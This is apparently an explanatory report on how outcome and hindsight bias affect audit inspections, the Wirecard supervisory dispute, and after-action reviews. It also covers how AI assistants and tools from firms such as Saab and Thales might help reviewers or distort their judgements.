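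Supervisors in the audit firm rate the junior staff who did the checking, and regulators inspect the firms. The regulator in the United States is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its staff inspected more than 200 firms in 2025 and looked at parts of over 880 audits, according to a board member's speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects audit firms. If a company collapses, a court may have to decide whether its auditor was negligent.

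When a supervisor rates an auditor's check, she usually knows whether it found anything, and a judge hears a case about an audit only because the company failed. Inspectors are better placed to avoid outcome bias, because most of the companies whose audits they review are still in business.

### Marking down checks that found nothing

Regulators want auditors to show professional scepticism by questioning the evidence and following up anything that doesn't fit. Most follow-ups find an innocent explanation. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated a 2016 experiment on how supervisors rate these follow-ups.

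In one study, 89 audit seniors from two large firms rated Sam, an invented junior. Sam noticed that a sporting goods division's revenue had grown by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about a fifth. He investigated, went well over his time budget and learned that the division had moved some work overseas. About half of the seniors read that the revenue figure was correct, and the others read that the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early, a misstatement.

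The seniors rated Sam on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 meant that he had met expectations. Their average rating was 3.26 if he found a misstatement and 1.65 if he didn't. This gap of 1.61 is nearly one standard deviation, compared with roughly 0.6 standard deviations in the large American survey of the bypass story. The averages in the comparable groups of the 2016 study were almost the same, at 3.18 and 1.69.

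Both ratings are above 0, so the seniors did not think Sam had done badly when he found nothing. They were also rating his overall performance, and some may have counted the discovery as a benefit to the team. But Sam could not have known the result when he decided to investigate. If one in ten such investigations finds a misstatement, a junior who always follows up will get the lower rating nine times out of ten. Brazel and colleagues ask whether staff who repeatedly get the lower rating stop looking for inconsistencies, but their experiment did not test this.

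The experiment also tested a remedy. For half of the seniors, the budget file explained the inconsistency, cited the auditing standards that called for more work and listed the extra tests. The gap in Sam's ratings was 1.68 points with the explanation and 1.54 without it. Seniors who saw the explanation were slightly more inclined to call the extra hours a normal cost when Sam found nothing, but they did not rate him higher. Thirteen seniors who had no detailed explanation later reported seeing one, but excluding everyone who made such mistakes did not change the conclusions. In the 2016 study, closer consultation between Sam and his supervisor did not remove the effect either.

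An AI assistant could easily write explanations like the one in the budget file, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to help. It might work better to have supervisors rate the decision to investigate before they know the result. Juniors often tell their supervisor about an inconsistency before they investigate it, and the assistant could then ask her to record whether it deserves the extra hours. Brazel and colleagues also suggest documenting several justified checks that found nothing, so that supervisors see how common they are. An assistant could collect these from old files. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment.

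### Auditors and judges looking back at a failed company

Auditors have to consider whether a company is likely to survive the next year. Anderson (2014), in *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Experienced And Inexperienced Auditors' Relevance Ratings*, gave 114 auditors the accounts of a troubled chemical manufacturer and asked them to estimate its chance of survival as of the last day of the audit. A third of them learned that it later filed for bankruptcy, a third learned that it survived, and a third did not learn the outcome. Anderson told those who knew the outcome to ignore it.

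The auditors' average estimate was 61% when they heard no result, 54% when they heard the company went bankrupt and 67% when they heard it survived. Each shift of about 6 points is only borderline significant, but the 13-point difference between the auditors who heard opposite results is unlikely to be due to chance. The shifts are about 0.37 standard deviations, close to the pooled average of 0.39 for hindsight bias in general.

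The auditors then rated how relevant ten facts had been. All three groups gave more weight to warning signs, such as the likely loss of a major customer, than to reassuring facts, such as a stable outlook for the industry. Anderson attributes this to training and to the serious consequences of missing a failure. Auditors who knew about the bankruptcy favoured the warning signs even more than those who knew nothing about the outcome.

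*Evaluation of auditor decisions* (1993) reports an experiment with 65 American judges and 58 auditors from one large firm. The judges rated an auditor's performance significantly lower than the auditors did, and the ratings showed hindsight bias. The lower ratings are a separate finding from the bias, since judges may simply expect more of auditors than auditors expect of one another, and hiding the result would not change that. Later studies are consistent with the finding of hindsight bias. Lowe and Reckers (2006) review them in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations* and call outcome effects in auditor lawsuits robust. Considering alternative outcomes helped Narsa's law students, but not the professional judges tested in 1997.

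Making judges less biased could have side effects. Bigus and Georgiou, in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, model an auditor who knows that a biased judge will give too little credit for documented work. Suppose investors would lose 100 on average without an audit, each unit of audit work costs 1, and *x* units reduce the expected loss to 100/(1 + *x*). Nine units then minimize the combined cost of audit work and expected losses, at 9 + 10 = 19. The law makes the auditor pay only if he did fewer than nine.

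If the judge overlooks four units of work, the auditor has to do 13 to be safe. That costs him less than the 19 he would bear by doing nine and losing in court, so he does four units too many. If the judge overlooks 12, being safe would take 21 units, so the auditor does better to stop at nine and lose in court. Training that reduced the judge's error from 12 units to four would therefore make the audit more wasteful. In this example, though, that result requires a judge so biased that he gives no credit for nine units of good work, and the effects found in experiments are much milder. When bias is mild, the best policy in the model is to remove as much of it as possible.

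### The Wirecard dispute

Wirecard, a German payments company, announced in June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing, and filed for bankruptcy days later. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, had been responsible for checking its published accounts first, and BaFin, the state supervisor, could take over. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed both bodies in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

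ESMA's reviewers concluded that FREP should have picked Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, because the press had published serious allegations. FREP replied that the findings were "distorted by hindsight bias". It argued that most coverage at the time had been very positive, and that the law expected it to find errors in cooperating companies' accounts, not to uncover an elaborate fraud. BaFin acknowledged the reviewers' efforts but thought hindsight could not be completely ruled out.

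The reviewers recognized the risk of hindsight bias, so they tried to disregard what had since become known about Wirecard and challenged one another to do so. These precautions are weak, since Fischhoff's students and Anderson's auditors also tried to disregard the result, with little success. But hindsight bias affects some findings more than others. ESMA found that BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings, and that some of its market abuse staff had traded Wirecard securities. That weakness would have existed even if Wirecard had been honest. Hindsight is a greater problem in judging whether the early press reports should have triggered an examination, because that depends on how alarming they looked among everything else published then.

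A stronger review could have tested this by compiling the press coverage of 30 German companies from 2016 and 2017, removing the names, and asking supervisors from other countries which three they would examine. An AI assistant could find the articles, including the favourable ones that FREP and BaFin thought the reviewers had neglected. It should not choose which companies to examine, because a current model has been trained on text about Wirecard's collapse, so it might recognise the company even without the name.

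This dispute concerned the supervisors and did not settle whether Wirecard's auditor, EY, had been negligent. EY had approved the accounts for years before refusing to sign those for 2019.

### What regulators and firms say about AI

The FRC (2025) wrote that AI tools were "moving beyond experimentation" in certain audits by mid-2025. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that most of the six largest British firms had established procedures for approving automated tools but were still adapting those procedures to the risks of AI. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reported that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain replied that the effect was subjective and that the firm monitored the adoption of its tools.

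In March 2026 the FRC published what it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI, which produces text, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. According to its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the human auditor remains accountable, and the guidance does not respond to deficiencies found in audits.

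Several risks described in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) also apply to an assistant that helps a reviewer. A tool that summarises a long document without further instructions may shorten every part equally and lose important passages. An auditor who uploads last year's memo may give the tool outdated facts, which then affect what it treats as important. The guidance's safeguards include human review, using a second model to check the first, and running the same task several times.

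American regulators have moved more slowly. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear principles for responsible AI use (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). In 2026, the board asked for public comment on possible changes to its standards because of AI (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*).

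Announcements of AI in audits come before confirmed use, especially for agents. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reported that firms such as PwC and Deloitte were adopting agentic AI for tasks like analysing financial statements. Four months later, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) still described agentic AI in audits as expected in the near future. The two accounts may differ because a firm can build and adopt a tool long before its auditors rely on it for evidence.

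| Use of AI in audits | Status |
|---|---|
| Reviewing board minutes and complex contracts | In use at Deloitte in 2025, according to Accountancy Age |
| Performing audit procedures and writing documentation | In use at some British firms by July 2026, according to the FRC |
| Agents that coordinate several audit tasks | Announced by large firms; the FRC still expected them in July 2026 |

There seems to be no public account of inspectors using an AI assistant to judge an audit. The FRC does disclose that it uses an AI tool to convert documents into web pages, and it warns readers that nobody has checked the result.

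PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 28% of the EY audits they examined in 2024 and in 5% in 2025. EY attributes the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026).

The drop is real, but its cause is unknown. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) puts the probability that it arose by chance at 1 in 6,000, and the probability for the four largest firms' combined improvement at 1 in 14,000. Better audits could explain the change, but so could a change in how inspectors work or in how strict the regulator wants to be. Showing that AI contributed would require comparing audits done with and without it that the same inspectors reviewed in the same year.

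### How auditors respond to AI

Experiments on auditors and AI have mostly tested whether auditors accept its advice. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments that Mark Peecher and colleagues ran on experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before working through an audit case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about a weakness were more likely to discount good advice that drew on AI. Peecher's team thinks that pressure to learn AI makes auditors feel inadequate, and that they defend themselves by dismissing what it produces.

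The advice in the case was good, so relying on it more was an improvement. The result doesn't show whether more confident auditors would also reject bad advice, so a firm that used the writing exercise would need to test that with planted errors. However, auditors may often rely too little on AI. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, cite a 2022 experiment by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors gave less weight to contradictory evidence from an AI system than to the same evidence from a human specialist.

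Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on what happens after auditors hand work to AI. In the first, junior auditors either estimate a bank's loan losses themselves or have a generative AI tool do it, then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors do the same and then move on to a different audit task, which tests whether their judgment has suffered. Some of them first rank reasons for finding work rewarding, to test whether this protects them. Holmstrom and Peters predict that using AI will lower motivation and, through it, the quality of judgment, but their proposal has no results yet.

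According to the PCAOB board member, junior auditors learn scepticism by doing basic checks. The member worries that if AI does those checks, its work will eventually have to be reviewed by people who never did them.

No published study seems to have tested whether an AI assistant reduces hindsight bias or outcome bias in auditing. One reason may be the number of auditors such a study would need. If it reused Anderson's case, with its 13-point gap, it would need about 240 auditors in each of four groups, or 960 in total, to detect an assistant that halved the gap, by the same formula as for the hospital test. Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of Peecher's colleagues, says it is difficult to get access to auditors at all.

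### Which steps suit an inspection

The dated record is the easiest step to transfer to audits. Working papers show who did each check, who reviewed it and when, so an assistant can list the evidence that existed when the auditor signed and flag anything added later. The FRC also expects auditors to record their use of AI tools in the audit file (*AI in audit*, 2025), although firms may keep some of the technical documentation centrally.

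An outcome-blind review is also feasible because the date of the auditor's opinion provides a natural cut-off. In a case like the chemical manufacturer's, the assistant would list the warning signs and reassuring facts from before that date together, citing the page where the auditor dealt with each. Redaction can hide the outcome for little-known companies, but it can't hide a famous collapse from an inspector who follows the news. Those cases would require reviewers from elsewhere or a batch of similar files, as in the lawsuit over the missed fractures.

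The base rate of company failure is less useful to an audit inspector than to a court. A court may need to know how foreseeable the failure was, and public records can show how many companies with similar accounts failed within a year. An inspector mainly asks whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. If the auditor responded properly to the risk, the answer should be the same whether the company had a 2% or a 20% chance of failing within the year.

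Judging whether the auditor challenged the company's managers enough is the hardest part of an inspection for an AI assistant to help with. In 2025/26 the FRC reported findings in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment, which is whether an asset has lost value. Most of these findings concerned how auditors had evaluated and challenged key assumptions. A forecast based on such assumptions can look reckless if the company later goes bankrupt and reasonable if it doesn't, and an assistant can't supply a correct figure because none exists. It can show which assumptions the auditor questioned, but the inspector has to decide whether that was enough, preferably before she knows what happened to the company.

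Working papers are also less complete than the rules require. The FRC reports that professional bodies inspecting smaller British audits found gaps in supporting evidence and incomplete documentation of conclusions. A gap may mean that the auditor skipped a check or did it without recording it, so an assistant that treats every gap as a skipped check will judge some auditors too harshly.

AI-written documentation creates the opposite problem. In the invented hospital case, thorough notes counted in the doctor's favor because careless doctors seldom wrote them. If AI gives every audit file equally polished papers, inspectors will learn less from them about how careful the auditor was, and can fairly give more weight to a client's later collapse. Inspectors will then need the tool's logs and the underlying documents, such as bank confirmations.

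According to the FRC's guidance, a firm may reasonably accept a higher risk of faulty AI output if the whole procedure still lowers the risk of missing a misstatement. An inspector who finds an AI error in the file may still conclude that the firm should never have used the tool. She should instead judge that choice by what the firm's testing had shown when it approved the tool, and judge separately whether the auditor should have caught the error.

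The way regulators choose audits may also bias inspectors. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB chair, wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That may direct effort to the right places, but an inspector who knows that an audit was chosen as risky may start out suspicious. In 2025/26 the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between these and the other audits it inspected there. A regulator could keep such a sample and not tell inspectors which group a file came from until they have recorded their findings.

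## AI assistance in after-action reviews and incident investigations

In an after-action review, the people who took part in an event discuss it, usually straight afterwards, so that they do better next time. An audit inspector, by contrast, judges other people's work, often months after they finished it. The US Army developed after-action reviews for training exercises, and hospitals, airlines and other organisations have adopted them, often under the name "debrief".

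### How the Army's review works

Until the 1970s, umpires decided who had won a mock battle. They weighed such things as the size, speed and noise of the attacking unit, then lectured the soldiers on their mistakes (Morrison and Meliza, 1999, *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*). The soldiers resented the lectures and often didn't believe the verdicts.

Army researchers replaced the lecture in the mid-1970s. By then they had better evidence, because a system introduced in 1973 put a telescope on each rifle and a number on each helmet. A soldier who could read an opponent's number fired a blank and reported the number, and a controller counted the opponent as hit. They also borrowed from the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who interviewed groups of soldiers immediately after Second World War battles to find out what had happened, without punishing anyone.

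The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) describes a review with four steps. The group reviews what was supposed to happen, establishes what did happen, works out what went right or wrong, and decides how to do the task differently. A facilitator asks open questions, and a platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announced a newer manual, under which soldiers are still supposed to discover for themselves how to improve.

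In an invented example from Morrison and Meliza, one tank platoon fails to cover another with fire, and the enemy destroys the second platoon as it crosses open ground. In the review, the company discovers that the first platoon reached its position late. The company then looks for better ways to coordinate covering fire with movement.

### Evidence that reviews improve performance

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of *d* = 0.67, which they put at about 25%. This probably means that the average person who is debriefed would score at about the 75th percentile of people who aren't, not that scores rise by a quarter. The effect was similar in medical and other samples, and in simulations and real work. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis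 of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies and found a *d* of 0.79.

Reviews very likely help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the quality of the first analysis as modest because it mixed randomised with non-randomised studies and their results varied widely. It rates the second lower, partly because the tests for missing unpublished studies gave mixed results.

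Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only studies that measured performance. A group can perform better after a review even if its explanation of what went wrong is biased, so these results don't show that reviews are free of hindsight bias.

They also counted a session as a debrief only if the participants worked things out for themselves, and left out studies in which a coach simply told people how to improve. An AI assistant that tells a platoon what it did wrong therefore falls outside this evidence and is closer to the umpire's lecture. Keiser and Arthur found that in some of the most effective reviews, participants led the discussion and had an objective record of their performance. That result supports using an assistant that shows the record and leaves the conclusions to the group.

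### How the result gets into the discussion

Everyone in an after-action review knows how the exercise ended. In Morrison and Meliza's account, the group first agrees on the facts, and the facilitator then picks out the key outcomes and asks why they happened, so the explanation starts from the result. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Unit Training Management Guide* likewise has analysts relate events in the battle to what followed, but it also has the group discuss other courses of action.

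In the tank example, the late arrival stands out because the enemy was watching the open ground. If the enemy had been elsewhere, the second platoon would have crossed safely, and the group might never have mentioned that the first was late. The result can also influence how the group answers the earlier question of what happened, since people with 45 minutes to cover hundreds of events will choose the ones that seem to explain the ending. Rifle telescopes, and later lasers, made it easier to agree on who was hit but could not show how likely the hit had been.

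Instructors in hospital simulations face the same problem. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) describes a session in which a medical student and a nursing student treat a patient who feels sick and dizzy. His blood pressure falls slightly, and they hurry to give him fluids. It recovers briefly, then drops until his heart stops. The medical student doesn't send the nurse for help until then. After watching the video, he says he should have called much earlier. The instructor agrees, and several other students say they will call early in future.

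Motavalli and Nestel think this lesson is too simple. Before the collapse, sending the nurse away would have halved the patient's team while treatment seemed to be working. The students may have learned only to pass simulations in which the patient always gets worse. If the script makes his heart stop whatever they do, the collapse isn't evidence about the quality of their treatment.

Instructors are especially prone to hindsight bias because they run the same scenario many times. Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024) argue in *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* that each repetition makes it harder for instructors to recall how the case looked the first time. They may then judge students harshly for missing what they themselves have long known. Meguerdichian and colleagues base this argument on earlier research and their own experience as instructors, not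 on an experiment.

Repetition also produces data that could correct the problem. Suppose 40 pairs of students have played the scenario, and 31 of them had not called for help by the time the blood pressure recovered. An assistant could extract that count from the recordings and show it to the instructor before the debrief. She would see that waiting was the usual response and could ask what about the situation encouraged it.

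### One clinical story with three endings

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) observed doctors' opinions change as they learned the outcome of a case. They gave groups of doctors in England and Wales a story based on a real case from a database of homicide investigations. Each group discussed the patient's risk without knowing what had happened. Halfway through the discussion, the researchers told them one of three outcomes: the patient killed himself, he killed someone else, or no one was harmed.

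The doctors kept the treatment plans they had favoured, but learning the outcome changed how they saw the case. Those who heard about a homicide stressed passages about danger to others more than they had before, while those who heard that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan. Doctors became less sure of their own plans when the outcome surprised them.

These preliminary results come from a sample of ten, and the researchers describe the changes without measuring them. The results still suggest a refinement to outcome-blind review. A reviewer who writes down only her verdict before learning the outcome may keep the verdict but rewrite her reasons, so she should also list beforehand the facts she considers most important. In the invented hospital case, the list would show whether the flag on the heart tracing mattered to her before she heard about the heart attack.

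### AI tools for exercises and incident reports

Technology is common in after-action reviews, but organisations have little guidance on using it well. Keiser examined 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology mostly supported the exercise itself (92% of reviews) or provided feedback on performance (52%).

Saab, a Swedish defence company, collects data during exercises from sensors and GPS devices on soldiers and vehicles. In December 2025 it launched Training Data Insights, which analyses such data with statistics, machine learning and customised language models, according to Ebbutt, in *Saab launches AI-based training analysis, announces new live-training contract*. Saab has built a review tool called A3R (Automated After-Action Review) on top of it. A user can ask how a platoon performed, and A3R lists what succeeded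 and what failed, judged against objectives the user entered beforehand.

Saab planned to release a first basic version of A3R, its AI-assisted after-action review platform, by the end of June 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Saab developing minimally viable AI-assisted after-action review platform* (2025). On 1 December 2026, Halldale's *AI Turns Exercise Data Into After-Action Insights* reported that Saab was showing A3R for the first time, at a training conference in Orlando, and that armed forces were already testing it. Halldale reported no results from the tests, and it is unclear whether any customer had A3R by June.

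One Saab manager told Breaking Defense that the company sometimes calls A3R's output "God's truth", because GPS shows exactly where everyone was. GPS data can settle an argument over whether a platoon arrived late, but it can't show what the platoon's leader could see or thought was happening. Another manager said that A3R would not miss things, but that customers have to decide what they value. Whoever enters the objectives therefore still influences the assessment.

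The French company Thales launched Gladiator Training Data Analytics in June 2026. According to Thales's press release, *Eurosatory 2026* (2026), within minutes of the end of an exercise the platform produces a timeline of engagements, a replay, and measures such as how well a unit concentrated its forces. It also transcribes radio traffic. Hill (2026) reported in *Eurosatory 2026* that unnamed armies had already tried it. Thales announced no results from those trials.

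The radio transcripts may be the most useful feature for reducing hindsight bias, because they let the dated record show what a commander had heard and when. But someone has to check the important passages against the audio, since transcription software can make mistakes when the radio is noisy.

In *Optimizing After Action Reports in Air Force Contracting*, Blakely, Reyes and Napier (2024), who work in US Air Force contracting, designed a standard template for written reports and a trial method for analysing completed reports with AI. They assessed AI tools by how well the tools suited the template, which does not show whether the tools would draw the right lessons from the reports. They considered their hypothesis about advanced data analysis only partly confirmed.

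Language models can also draft reports after software failures or hospital incidents. The person requesting the draft normally knows the outcome and includes it in the request. Suppose a website fails 20 minutes after an alert, and the same alert had sounded 44 other times that month without a failure. A draft could accurately state that engineers did not act on a warning 20 minutes before the failure, but a reader would judge them differently if the draft also mentioned the other 44 alerts. An organisation testing such a tool should therefore measure more than the time it saves. For example, it could request drafts with and without the failure and compare which alerts they mention.

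### Comparing a decision with the best course found afterwards

Saab's *Instant learning, long-term results* describes the company's platform, which compares what units did with the battle plan and identifies deviations. The plan existed before the battle, so it is a fairer standard than one that depends on the result. But commanders sometimes have good reason to depart from a plan, and the same deviation looks like initiative after a victory and the cause after a defeat. The tool could reduce this effect by also showing how often winning units deviated in the same way.

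A more advanced tool could work out which course would have won, given where the enemy turned out to be. Suppose a commander must send vehicles down one of two roads. His scouts' reports imply a 30% chance that the enemy is on the north road and a 70% chance that it is on the south road. He chooses the north road and drives into an ambush. The tool calculates that taking the south road would have saved nine vehicles.

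The report is correct but a poor judgement of his decision. In 100 such exercises, a commander who always makes the better choice will meet the enemy 30 times, and the tool will fault him each of those times. It will also approve of the south road in those 30 exercises, although the south road was the worse choice.

Such a comparison can strengthen hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. "If only he had taken the south road" makes the loss seem more predictable, just as "if only he had admitted him" does for the heart attack. The figure of nine vehicles makes the alternative vivid, and the tool shows no run in which taking the south road ended in disaster. This is an inference from experiments that did not use AI review tools. A replay could add to the effect. Motavalli and Nestel warn that video may increase hindsight bias because it shows events leading smoothly to their outcome, although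 some instructors expect it to reduce the bias.

In a computer simulation, the tool can compare the choices more fairly by restarting from the moment of the decision. It would run each choice 100 times, with the enemy on the north road in 30 runs and on the south road in 70. The group would then see 30 ambushes for the north road and 70 for the south. Someone has to set the 30% from the scouts' reports alone, preferably a person who doesn't know where the enemy was. The number of vehicles lost in each ambush depends on how realistic the simulation is.

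Reviewers can still learn from the best course of action identified afterwards, because it can show which information was missing. If a ten-minute drone flight would have revealed an ambush, the unit can send a drone next time without concluding that the commander chose badly.

### A session that holds back the result

A review that uses these tools can still limit the influence of the result by controlling when the group sees each piece of information. The Army's guide recommends stopping points during an exercise, for example after a commander issues orders or when a unit reaches a new position. Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing before important outcomes specifically to reduce hindsight bias.

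| Stage | What the group does | What the tool shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses during the exercise | Leaders write down what they know, what they expect and how likely it is | Nothing; it only stores the notes |
| What was planned? | Reviews the orders | The plan and its objectives |
| What happened? | Follows the replay up to each decision and says what could have come next | Only reports and sightings that had reached the decision-maker |
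| Why? | Describes two ways the same decision could have ended differently, then discusses the result | The full replay, deviations from the plan, and repeated runs from the decision |
| What should change? | Agrees on changes and who will make them | The best course found afterwards, with the information it would have required |

By the time the discussion starts, the participants know how the exercise ended, so the notes from the pauses are the only judgements that the result could not influence. To test the session, the facilitator asks the leaders at the end to recall the probabilities they wrote down. If the commander wrote 30% for an ambush on the north road and remembers 50%, the review has probably not removed hindsight bias. Units could compare the size of this error in the new session and in their usual one. They would also have to check that the pauses don't spoil the training,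 because soldiers who have just considered an ambush may watch for one more carefully.

A real incident can't be paused, but the hospital in the invented case could turn the discharge into a simulation that ends when the doctor decides whether to send the man home. Motavalli and Nestel also recommend ending some scenarios before the patient gets worse. Doctors who have not heard about the heart attack would go through the simulation with the same eleven other patients and the same interruptions. If most of them also send him home, the hospital will have learned something about its working conditions that a discussion among the original staff might not reveal. An instructor who has never run the scenario should lead the debrief.

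### Whether people speak less freely when an AI records them

An after-action review depends on people admitting mistakes that no sensor can detect, such as misreading a map or being too frightened to move. They may keep quiet if an AI assistant is recording them. The Army's guide warns that a critique focused on what went wrong stops candid discussion. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals that found people become more defensive and share less information when they think a rating could lead to punishment. That research is about ratings rather than recordings, but a soldier who doesn't know who will read a transcript has similar reasons to be careful.

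The value of a recording tool depends largely on whether it records the exercise or the discussion. Keiser and Arthur's finding on objective records supports recording the exercise, which may also help junior soldiers speak up. Saab's managers point out that a senior officer can't use rank to win an argument about positions when GPS data show he is wrong. A recording of the discussion adds much less evidence about the exercise, and it captures the admissions that people might be afraid to make.

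How the results will be used also matters. Saab promotes its analysis as a way to compare units and track their readiness for combat, and commanders reasonably want that information. But if the same system stores what a platoon leader says in the review, he has a reason to defend his platoon instead of examining its mistakes. Hospital staff face a similar conflict when a learning review could be used in a disciplinary case.

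The simplest compromise is to record the exercise but not the discussion. The group would write its own list of agreed changes, and only that list would go to the assistant. This loses the reasoning behind the changes, so other units may not be able to tell whether the changes apply to them. The participants could add a short explanation that names no one and that they have all approved.

A unit can also test whether recording makes people less willing to admit mistakes. It would randomly choose which discussions to record, tell the participants in advance, and have the facilitator count the mistakes people volunteer that the sensor data could not have shown. If recorded groups admit clearly fewer, recording is worthwhile only when the transcripts are useful enough to make up for what people no longer say.
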